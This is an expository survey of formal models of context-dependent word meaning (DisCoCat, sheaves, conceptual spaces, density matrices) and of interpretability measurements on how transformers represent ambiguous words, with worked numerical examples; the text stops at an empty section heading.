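# Sheaf, category and conceptual-space models of context-dependent meaning, and what they tell us about transformers

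## Context-dependent meaning and the tools for studying it in transformers

Context-dependent meaning is the part of a word's or phrase's meaning that changes with the surrounding text. Linguists, logicians and mathematicians have proposed several formal models of it, most of them for human language. Transformers, the neural networks used in large language models, handle context-dependent meaning by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so researchers have begun to ask whether the formal models describe that arithmetic accurately and usefully.

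Context affects a word's meaning in three main ways. "Bank" has two unrelated senses, and a nearby word such as "pond" or "loan" usually settles which one applies. "Red" has roughly one sense, but the colour shifts with the noun, so red wine is close to purple and red hair is close to orange. "It" has hardly any meaning of its own and usually gets its meaning from elsewhere in the text, which linguists call anaphora. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate anaphora with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired". Here "it" is the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" would make it the road. A theory that explains "bank" well may not explain "it" at all, so it helps to consider all three cases.

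Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes "co-text", the text around a word, from context in the broad sense, which includes the situation and the world the speakers live in. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and the co-text may not settle which. Language models compute on co-text alone, so for them "context" has to mean co-text. Durt concludes that they do not understand meaning, but one can study how they use co-text without settling that dispute.

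### Word vectors from counts

Distributional semantics is the study of word meaning through the company words keep. In the 1950s linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. To make use of this, one counts. For each word, go through a large body of text and record how often every other word appears within, say, four words of it. The row of counts is the word's vector. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

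| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On these five columns, the cosine is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital". Vectors used in practice have thousands of columns, or a few hundred learned numbers in place of raw counts.

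Every occurrence of "bank" shares one such vector, called a static vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the word's senses would have had separately. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that the weights are the senses' relative frequencies. If three quarters of the occurrences of "bank" were financial, its vector would be about 0.75 of the financial vector plus 0.25 of the riverside one. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With GloVe, a widely used method for learning word vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 when they merged ten pairs and 0.77 when they merged 30,000. A static vector therefore contains all the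 word's senses, in proportions that stay the same whatever sentence the word appears in.

Adding word vectors partly gets around this. Boleda (2019), in *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, discusses "cut cost", where adding the vector for "cost" shifts "cut" away from knives and towards reduction. But addition ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Counting whole phrases as if they were words doesn't work either, because most phrases and sentences are too rare for their counts to be meaningful (*Linguistic Matrix Theory*, 2017). This shortage of data is one motive for DisCoCat, the categorical compositional distributional model, in which grammar determines how the words' vectors and tensors combine.

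### How attention makes a vector depend on its context

A transformer language model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. In the 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. Each token starts with a fixed vector, as in the static case. A stack of layers then revises this vector, using attention to bring in information from the other tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made attention the basis of the whole architecture.

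The layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, including its own, and divides by the square root of the key's length in numbers, d_k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The result is the weighted sum of the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

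Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A toy case shows the effect on "bank". Let vectors have two numbers, the first for money and the second for water. Let "bank" be (1, 1), "pond" (0, 2), "loan" (2, 0) and "the" (0, 0), and suppose that the three learned matrices leave vectors unchanged. For the last token of the sequence "pond the bank", with d_k = 2:

| Token | Score against "bank" | Weight | Weight × value |
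|---|---|---|---|
| pond | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 0.446 | (0, 0.892) |
| the | 0 | 0.108 | (0, 0) |
| bank | 2/√2 = 1.41 | 0.446 | (0.446, 0.446) |

The last column adds up to (0.446, 1.338). The layer adds this to the original (1, 1) and gets about (1.45, 2.34), so the vector for "bank" now points more towards water. With "loan" in place of "pond", the result is (2.34, 1.45). The two occurrences of "bank" began with identical vectors, and after one step of attention their cosine is 0.89.

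An activation is the vector a transformer computes for a token at a given layer. A vector of two numbers would look like (1.45, 2.34); the original transformer used 512 numbers per token. Each of its attention layers ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head had its own matrices, so different heads could pick up different relations between words. After attention, a small network called a feedforward layer processes each token separately. The attention and feedforward layers add their outputs to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total, from the first fixed vector up to the last layer, is the token's residual stream.

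Vaswani and colleagues plotted the attention weights of two heads in the fifth of six layers. When updating "its", both heads concentrated their weight sharply on a few words. The paper calls them "apparently involved in anaphora resolution". That caution is justified, because the plot covers only one sentence and the paper did not test the effect of switching the heads off.

Most current language models are causal, meaning that a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. In the chicken sentence, everything up to and including "it" is the same whether the ending is "tired" or "wide", so the activation of "it" is identical in both versions at every layer. Jurafsky and Martin remark that at this point the representation might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. Likewise, the activation of "red" is the same whether "wine" or "hair" follows. To find a difference, an experimenter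 has to read the activation at a later token, put the informative words first, or use a bidirectional model such as BERT, in which tokens also draw on what follows them.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can extract. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers remove part of an activation and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a vector to an activation to change the output in a chosen way. For example, researchers at Anthropic raised the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

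*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this gap between the information that forms in a model and the information the model uses. It also shows that results depend heavily on what researchers probe for. A small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello had looked like a failure because linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed for "my piece" against "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the model had already represented the board in terms they had not tried.

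The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a version in which each concept has its own vector and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. For example, the activation for "bank" could have a large component along a riverside direction after "pond" and almost none after "loan".

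The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that all concepts are directions. Language models represent the days of the week and the months on a circle, and Lee and colleagues list several other curved cases. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one place in it, one concept and one set of test data, and to state whether it concerns the concept's presence or its use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses, each with a different criterion for when representations are the same.

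A model seems to track far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the directions that represent them cannot all be at right angles. Storing concepts in overlapping directions like this is called superposition. The overlap causes errors when the concepts are read. For example, if three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and only the first is present, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two gives −0.5 instead of 0. These errors stay tolerable as long as few concepts are present at a time, but they interfere with steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also pick up other factors that occurred with the target by chance. A "riverside" direction learned from sentences about ponds could easily be partly a direction for the outdoors.

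A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the crowding by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Arora and colleagues did much the same to static word vectors in 2016, using about 2000 shared "discourse atoms" that let them link the clothing sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket". Sparse autoencoder dictionaries often contain entries that people can recognise, but *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than plain linear methods. A framework for finding the sense of "bank" in an activation therefore has to outperform a linear probe as well as a sparse autoencoder.

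### The mathematics in plain words

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and the way a chain of arrows is grouped does not affect the result. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is combined with unchanged. Pieces of text form a category if each piece has an arrow to every piece that contains it. For example, the arrow from "red" to "red wine" combines with the arrow from "red wine" to "a glass of red wine" to give an arrow from "red" to "a glass of red wine". A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves composition. Word count is a simple functor that sends each text to a number and each arrow to a "less than or equal to" relation, so chains of containment become chains of inequalities. DisCoCat uses a functor from grammar to vector spaces.

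A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, while a ring and a crescent are not. Peter Gärdenfors models concepts as convex regions of a conceptual space, which has meaningful dimensions such as hue and brightness. So if two shades count as red, every shade between them must count as red too.

A sheaf is a rule for combining local information. It assigns data to each piece of something and has comparison maps that restrict each piece's data to the places where pieces overlap. It also has a gluing condition, which requires that data that agree on the overlaps fit together into a whole in exactly one way. For example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" and "it was too tired" are two pieces that overlap in "it". In the first piece, "it" can be the chicken or the road. In the second, "it" can be anything that can get tired.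 The comparison maps send each reading to whether "it" is a living thing. Only the chicken reading matches the second piece, so one combined reading survives. A global section is a single assignment to the whole that agrees with every piece.

Sometimes no choice of referents satisfies every constraint in a text. Suppose that a text has three pronouns and two people they could refer to, and that each pair of pronouns must refer to different people. This requirement is easy to meet for any one pair but impossible to meet for all three at once, because with only two people, at least two of the pronouns must refer to the same person.

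Physicists use "contextuality" for a failure of this kind among probabilities. Locally observed probability distributions show quantum-like contextuality when no single joint distribution could produce them all. This is easily confused with context-dependence in the linguist's sense, where a word's meaning changes with its context. For example, the riverside sense of "bank" might have a probability of 0.1 in general and 0.9 after "pond". The meaning of "bank" then depends on context, but it isn't contextual in the physicist's sense, because a single joint distribution over senses and neighbouring words accounts for both numbers.

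### Three questions for any framework

*Does it only redescribe the model?* Each layer of a transformer is a function, and functions compose, so anyone can describe a transformer as a chain of arrows in a category. That description is just as correct for a network with random weights, so it cannot by itself explain how a trained network handles "red wine".

One test of a measurement is whether it captures something that a simpler statistic does not. Lee and colleagues report a case that failed this test. According to a theory of linear representations, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should have vectors at right angles under a suitable measure. Measurements on the model LLaMA 2 seemed to support this. Other researchers then observed that random vectors in a space of that size are also nearly at right angles, so the measurements, though sound, gave the theory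 little support. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016.

*Does the framework predict an outcome that someone then checked against a control?* Suppose a framework identifies the part of an activation that carries the sense of "bank". Ablating that part should spoil the predictions that depend on the sense, and ablating a random part of the same size should do much less damage. Without the second ablation, the damage from the first might only show that removing any part of that size harms the model. An added prediction is a testable claim about a model that follows from the framework and not from a simpler statistic. Such a prediction can fail, and a failure with a proper control is more useful than another correct redescription.

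## What has been measured about context-sensitive words inside transformers

Any framework for context-dependent meaning has to fit what researchers have measured in trained models. Most of these measurements use ambiguous words such as "bank", because people have labelled large collections of text with word senses, and experimenters can check their results against the labels.

### Senses across layers

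The first studies used BERT and other models of its generation. In 2019 Ethayarajh found that a word's activations become more specific to their context in the upper layers, so two occurrences of "bank" grow less alike with depth. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) credits that study and one by Wiedemann and colleagues with also finding that activations cluster by word before they cluster by sense. According to Grindrod's *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026), Nair and colleagues compared BERT with human judgements in 2020 and found that senses people rated as unrelated lay farther apart in the model than related ones.

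In causal models the separation doesn't simply grow. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three of them. Their test set had about 160 pairs of sentences with homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated ("bank"), and about 90 with polysemes, whose meanings are related ("mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device). At each layer they measured the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between the word's two activations. The results for homonyms were:

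| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Polysemes showed the same pattern, with a slightly lower peak in GPT-2 (0.188). But the model's next-word predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2 the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late ones. The cosine of late activations therefore understates how well the model distinguishes the senses.

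Scott and colleagues also copied the word's activation from one sentence into the other (activation patching) and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched the sentence the activation came from. For homonyms, the share was 0.23 to 0.34 with early layers, 0.66 to 0.79 with middle layers and at least 0.95 with late layers. For polysemes, it was similar, at 0.24 to 0.41 with early layers, 0.56 to 0.78 with middle layers and 0.93 to 0.97 with late layers. The late-layer figures are close to automatic, because a model computes its next-token prediction from the current token's last activation. The middle-layer figures are more informative, because the many layers that follow could have overridden the swap.

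The sentence pairs are a weak point. In one pair, "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the clues to the meaning of "bank" come after the word. In a causal model, the activation at "bank" depends only on that word and the words before it, which are "The" in the first sentence and "I need to go to the" in the second, so the distance between the activations can't reflect rivers or deposits. Other pairs put the clue first, as in "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", but there the part of speech also changes.

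As a control, the researchers measured words that keep their sense when the sentence is reordered, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these words, compared with 0.55 for homonyms. But reordered sentences share all their vocabulary, so a fairer control would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

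A 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, described by Scott and colleagues, independently supports this rise and fall. Ma and colleagues scored homonyms in English and Chinese with a measure that corrects for the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions. In the Llama and Qwen families, separation rose and then fell in late layers, and the layer with the best separation differed between the families.

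### Word form against sense

Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have tagged each word's sense, and compared four kinds of pair: the same word in the same sense in two sentences, the same word in different senses (such as a financial bank and a riverbank), two synonyms, and two unrelated words. They recorded the activations of neurons, the individual units inside a feedforward layer, and computed the cosine similarity for each pair. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in different senses had a higher similarity than two synonyms.

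One study measured how much a word's form outweighs its meaning. It took the similarity between uses of the same word in different senses, subtracted the similarity between synonyms, and divided the result by the range from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. A ratio of 0 means that form and meaning count equally, and 1 means that form accounts for everything. In LLaMA-2-70B, the similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, which gave a ratio of 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29.

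Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do not merely inherit this pattern from the fixed vector each token starts with, but their own reference values make that doubtful. The starting vectors alone give ratios of 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model, so much of the effect could be left over from the starting vector, whose influence later layers gradually reduce.

Word sense is still easy to read out. On 20 ambiguous words from a standard test set, a simple linear classifier trained on GPT-2's neurons identified the right sense 88.3% of the time. Using only the quarter of neurons that differed most between senses raised accuracy to 89.8%, and using neurons that responded similarly to both senses lowered it to 83.6%. Results for Pythia-1B were similar. A framework that claims to locate word senses has to do better than this classifier, which uses no grammar, regions or sheaves.

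To test whether the model uses this information, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons in GPT-2, replacing their activations with average values. They tracked perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The table gives the change for sentences with each of a word's two senses, over 53 words:

| Neurons ablated | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
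| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Alike for both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The sense B neurons clearly matter for sense B. The result for sense A is less convincing, because removing random neurons changed the perplexity more, though in the opposite direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and polysemous words

An ideal sparse autoencoder would activate one feature for "bank" in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The test checks whether the same feature has the highest activation on the word in both sentences. With a good autoencoder,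 the feature should be the same when the word keeps its meaning and different when the meaning changes.

They ran it on publicly available autoencoders for three models. Because the two halves are equal in size, the paper's accuracy and recall figures also determine how often the top feature stayed the same when the meaning changed:

| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy (chance is 0.50) |
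|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | about 62% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | about 70% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | about 70% | 0.52 |

In Pythia and Gemma, a word's top feature carries almost no information about its sense. Some features do track senses, however. When Minegishi and colleagues projected GPT-2's top features for "space" onto the vocabulary, the one from a sentence about astronauts favoured "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the one from a sentence about a gap between teeth favoured "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The test can also miss sense information, because a word's strongest feature may have nothing to do with its meaning while a weaker one carries the sense.

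Autoencoders more often assigned different features to different meanings of a word in the deeper layers of GPT-2, from about the sixth onwards. Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model determines a word's meaning gradually. But they also calculate that an autoencoder with random features would score almost perfectly on this measure, because it would hardly ever assign the same feature twice. Autoencoders reconstruct deep layers less accurately, so some of the apparent improvement may be noise.

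Ait Hou and Hwa examined all the active features, not just the strongest. They counted a feature as insensitive to word sense if its average activation differed between two senses by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18–32% of the active features in GPT-2 and 19–36% in Pythia-410M were insensitive. A dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same share in GPT-2, so the blending of senses does not seem to come from having too few dictionary entries.

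They conclude that such features encode the form of the word, but their main example does not fit that description. It responds to 232 ambiguous words as different as "foot", "church" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, which is too often to identify any particular word. The label "blind to sense" probably covers both features that detect particular words and features that have little to do with words at all.

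### Prompts that rearrange word representations

A model learns the senses of "bank" in training, but a prompt can also give words new relations to each other. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) assigned familiar words to the points of a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid. For the grids, they took a random walk between neighbouring points and gave the resulting list of words to a model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt did not describe the grid, and the words' positions on it were unrelated to their usual meanings. Once the model had read enough of the list, the words' activations took on the layout of the grid.

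*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tracks this effect with two measures, for example on a grid of 25 words. The first, Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours on the grid have similar activations. In its usual form, it is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours' activations. If three words in a row have activations at 0, 5 and 1 on a line, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the prompt moves them to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. The energy would also fall if all the words collapsed onto one point, so the second measure tests whether distances between activations match distances on the grid.

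A model could predict the next word well without a map of the grid. A 4-by-4 grid allows only 48 different steps, so the model could soon rely on remembering which words had followed the current one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its tests on grids of 9 and 16 nouns, averaged over 200 random layouts. It measures the probability a model gives to valid neighbours and marks the point where copying an earlier step becomes possible.

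The grid-like geometry might have a simple cause too. Suppose attention just adds to each word's vector the average of the words that came just before it in the walk, which are always its neighbours. If all the original vectors are at right angles and each word has four neighbours, the cosine becomes 0.4 between adjacent words, 0.1 between diagonal neighbours, 0.05 between words two steps apart in a straight line, and 0 between words further apart. Local grid structure therefore appears without the model inferring a grid. A framework that explains the rearrangement by a richer structure has to predict something that this averaging would not produce.

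*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports that models often cannot apply the new arrangement flexibly to other tasks, which is also evidence against a full map. For some combinations of model and grid, the structure forms early and then degrades as the list gets longer.

### What single neurons contribute

The case for sparse autoencoders rested partly on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Several groups challenged this belief in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and about another 7% have two related functions. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it shifts with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing".

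In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, so in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) they call it a "context-gated steering vector". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

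In their main example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of a Gospel. The neuron has a single function when judged by its output, but it is active for two unrelated Johns, just as many of Ait Hou and Hwa's neurons are active for both kinds of bank. The two results are compatible. Both suggest that a neuron active for two senses need not be combining unrelated concepts for lack of room, and neither implies that each sense has its own neuron.

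Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, the sense of "bank" in a large model may depend on a great many of them. The reply does not test the 90% estimate.

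### The "transformer theory" of context and polysemy

Grindrod argues that the transformer architecture itself contains a theory of how context and meaning interact. The argument rests on the assumptions that language models interpret sentences, or are at least useful models of a system that does, and that a word's interpretation is its activation after attention has updated it.

Philosophers disagree about how much context affects meaning. Contextualists hold that it can change what any sentence says. For example, "The leaves are green" may be true or false of brown leaves painted green, depending on the purpose of the conversation. Semantic minimalists hold that words have standing meanings, which give each sentence a literal content whatever the occasion. A transformer resembles the contextualist picture in that attention alters practically every word's vector, including those of words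 that don't obviously depend on context as "I" and "this" do. But it is also close to minimalism, because every word has a fixed starting vector, which is the same kind of object as the final one and carries meaning of its own. In a version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of the starting vector for "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike".

The theory combines two accounts of polysemy in the same way. The fixed vector acts as a core meaning that context modifies, and the resulting vectors can fall anywhere in a continuous region of the space, so the possible readings are unlimited.

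Grindrod raises the most serious objection, which concerns homonyms. The readings of "book" as an object and as a text are plausibly variations on one core meaning, but this is much less plausible for "rock", whose starting vector in BERT has both "stone" and "punk" among its neighbours. Speakers don't think of the music as a kind of stone, and people process homonyms and polysemes differently in experiments. Grindrod replies that a single vector might also encode that a word has several separate meanings, and cites evidence from static vectors. Arora and colleagues' finding that such vectors are weighted sums of sense vectors also supports this. The reply defends the theory as a description of transformers more than as a theory of English.

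Causal models raise a further difficulty because a token's activation can't depend on later tokens. In "The bank of the river", the activation of "bank" contains nothing about the river, so it can't be the word's interpretation in that phrase. Anyone applying the theory would have to look for that interpretation in later tokens.

### Findings for the frameworks to meet

- Two senses of one word stay more alike than two synonyms do, although a linear classifier can tell the senses apart.
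- The distance between senses peaks in the middle layers and then shrinks, while the predictions continue to diverge.
- Homonyms and polysemes take much the same course through the layers.
- Many sparse autoencoder features respond alike to different senses, even in a larger dictionary.
- A prompt can rearrange familiar words into a new layout, which the model then often fails to use for other tasks.

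## Composing word vectors by grammar

*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) proposed the model now known as DisCoCat to avoid the limits of adding word vectors and of counting whole phrases. Nouns keep their ordinary vectors. Verbs and adjectives become functions that take those vectors as inputs, and the sentence's grammar determines which function applies to which input. Logicians had long treated verbs as functions from things to truth values. DisCoCat applies the same idea to vectors learned from text, so sentences can be more or less similar in meaning as well as true or false.

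### Grammar as cancellation

The grammar comes from the mathematician Joachim Lambek. In a pregroup grammar, every word has a type built from a few basic types, here n for a noun or noun phrase and s for a sentence. The type n also has a left adjoint nˡ and a right adjoint nʳ, which behave like empty slots. A slot and a noun cancel when they stand next to each other in the right order:

n nʳ → 1  and  nˡ n → 1

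Here 1 is the empty type, which drops out. A transitive verb such as "likes" has the type nʳ s nˡ, a sentence with one empty slot for a noun on its left and one on its right. "John likes Mary" then reduces as follows:

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s nˡ n → s

Only s remains, so the string is a sentence. "Likes John Mary" has the types (nʳ s nˡ) n n. One noun cancels, leaving nʳ s n, which cannot cancel further, so the string is not a sentence. An adjective has the type n nˡ, because it takes a noun on its right and returns a noun. Cancellation only sorts strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and it treats "likes" and "hates" identically.

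### From types to tensors

A functor carries these reductions over to vector spaces. It sends n to a space N of noun vectors and s to a space S of sentence vectors. It also sends both adjoints of n to N, since left and right adjoints coincide for vector spaces. It sends a string of types to the tensor product of their spaces, whose members are arrays called tensors, with one index per type. The number of indices is the tensor's order. A noun is therefore a vector, an adjective is a matrix, and a transitive verb is a tensor of order three in N ⊗ S ⊗ N.

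Each cancellation becomes an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Doing this over an index that two tensors share is called tensor contraction, and matrix multiplication is a familiar case. For a subject v, an object w and a verb C, entry j of the sentence vector is:

sentence_j = Σᵢ Σₖ vᵢ Cᵢⱼₖ wₖ

Coecke and colleagues originally paired each vector space with a grammatical type. A later version used a functor. *Translating and Evolving* (Bradley, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) defines a "language model" as such a functor, a usage that has nothing to do with predicting tokens.

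A small case shows the calculation. "Files" can mean registering a document or smoothing a surface. Let noun vectors record how strongly a noun goes with paperwork and with the body, so that "clerk" is (2, 1), "application" is (3, 1) and "nail" is (1, 3). Let sentence vectors record how far a sentence is about registering and about smoothing. The verb then has eight entries:

| Subject axis | Object axis | Registering | Smoothing |
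|---|---|---|---|
| paperwork | paperwork | 2 | 0 |
| paperwork | body | 0 | 1 |
| body | paperwork | 1 | 0 |
| body | body | 0 | 2 |

For "clerk files application", each row contributes the subject's number times the object's number times the verb's entry:

- Registering: 2×3×2 + 2×1×0 + 1×3×1 + 1×1×0 = 15
- Smoothing: 2×3×0 + 2×1×1 + 1×3×0 + 1×1×2 = 4

With "nail" as the object, the same steps give 5 for registering and 12 for smoothing, instead of 15 and 4. The new object has changed the stronger sense of "files" from registering to smoothing. Swapping the subject and object to get "nail files clerk" gives 10 and 7, so word order matters too.

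Under addition, replacing "application" with "nail" would shift every sentence vector by the same amount, whatever the verb. In the tensor model, the verb and the subject together determine the effect of the object. "Clerk files" turns any object (a, b) into (5a, 4b), while "nail files" turns it into (5a, 7b).

Coecke and colleagues define words like "not" by hand. In a sentence space with one axis for true and one for false, "not" is the matrix that swaps the axes. If "likes" is three quarters "loves" and one quarter "hates", then "does not like" is one quarter "loves" and three quarters "hates". They give the similarity of "John likes Mary" and "John does not like Mary" as 3/8. Scaling both vectors to length 1, as their definition requires, raises it to 0.6, which is rather high for a sentence and its negation.

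### Words as mixtures of senses

A noun such as "bank" still has a single vector in this scheme, which averages its senses. Piedeleu, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2015), in *Open System Categorical Quantum Semantics in Natural Language Processing*, replaced vectors with density matrices, which physicists use for a system whose state they do not know for certain. If a word has senses with vectors vᵢ of length 1 and probabilities pᵢ, its density matrix is:

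ρ = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ vᵢᵀ

The matrix v vᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries of v. A homonym is represented by a mixture of several such matrices, and a polyseme by just one, because its related senses are treated as one coherent concept.

Von Neumann entropy measures how mixed the matrix ρ is. It equals −Σ e ln e, summed over the eigenvalues e of ρ. It ranges from 0 for a single sense to ln d for an even mixture in d dimensions (*Quantum Methods for Managing Ambiguity in Natural Language Processing*, 2025).

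Suppose that "bank" is financial with probability 0.75 and riverside with probability 0.25, and that these senses have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The density matrix has 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To add a modifier, one can use a rule called Phaser, which Meyer and Lewis (2020), in *Modelling Lexical Ambiguity with Density Matrices*, tested alongside several others. It multiplies the noun's matrix on both sides by the square root of the modifier's matrix. With diagonal matrices, this just multiplies matching entries, and the results here are rescaled to add up to 1:

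| Phrase | Modifier's diagonal | Resulting diagonal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | none | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| savings bank | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.15 |
| river bank, weak modifier | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.56 |
| river bank, strong modifier | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.03, 0.97 | 0.13 |

The weak "river" makes the riverside sense the more likely one but does not change the entropy. Entropy therefore measures how uncertain the meaning is, not which sense is more likely. The calculation in this table is Bayes' rule, with the word's sense frequencies as the prior. Density matrices can express more than ordinary probabilities only when the sense vectors overlap or the matrices are not diagonal in the same basis.

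In a toy example by Piedeleu and colleagues, "queen" is represented as a mixture of three meanings, a monarch, a rock band and a chess piece. "Queen rules" remains ambiguous because a monarch and a band can both rule, while "queen rules England" leaves only the monarch. They also used vectors built from real text to measure the entropy of five ambiguous nouns, first alone and then with each of two adjectives and two relative clauses. Entropy fell in all 20 cases. For "vessel", it fell from 0.25 to 0.01 in "vessel that sails", but for "bank" it fell only from 0.21 to 0.20 in "water bank" and to 0.16 in "financial bank".

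Phaser can evidently drive entropy towards zero without finding the right sense of a word, so a fall in entropy is weaker evidence of disambiguation than it seems. Meyer and Lewis measured the entropy of ambiguous verbs before and after composing them with their arguments. In their best model, "run" had an entropy of 1.491, and "The family run the hotel" had 0.144. But Phaser also cut the entropy of a baseline model from 0.344 to 0.007 on a set of two-word sentences, although that model's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's judgements (−0.06). The other composition rules often raised entropy.

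### Tests on ambiguous verbs

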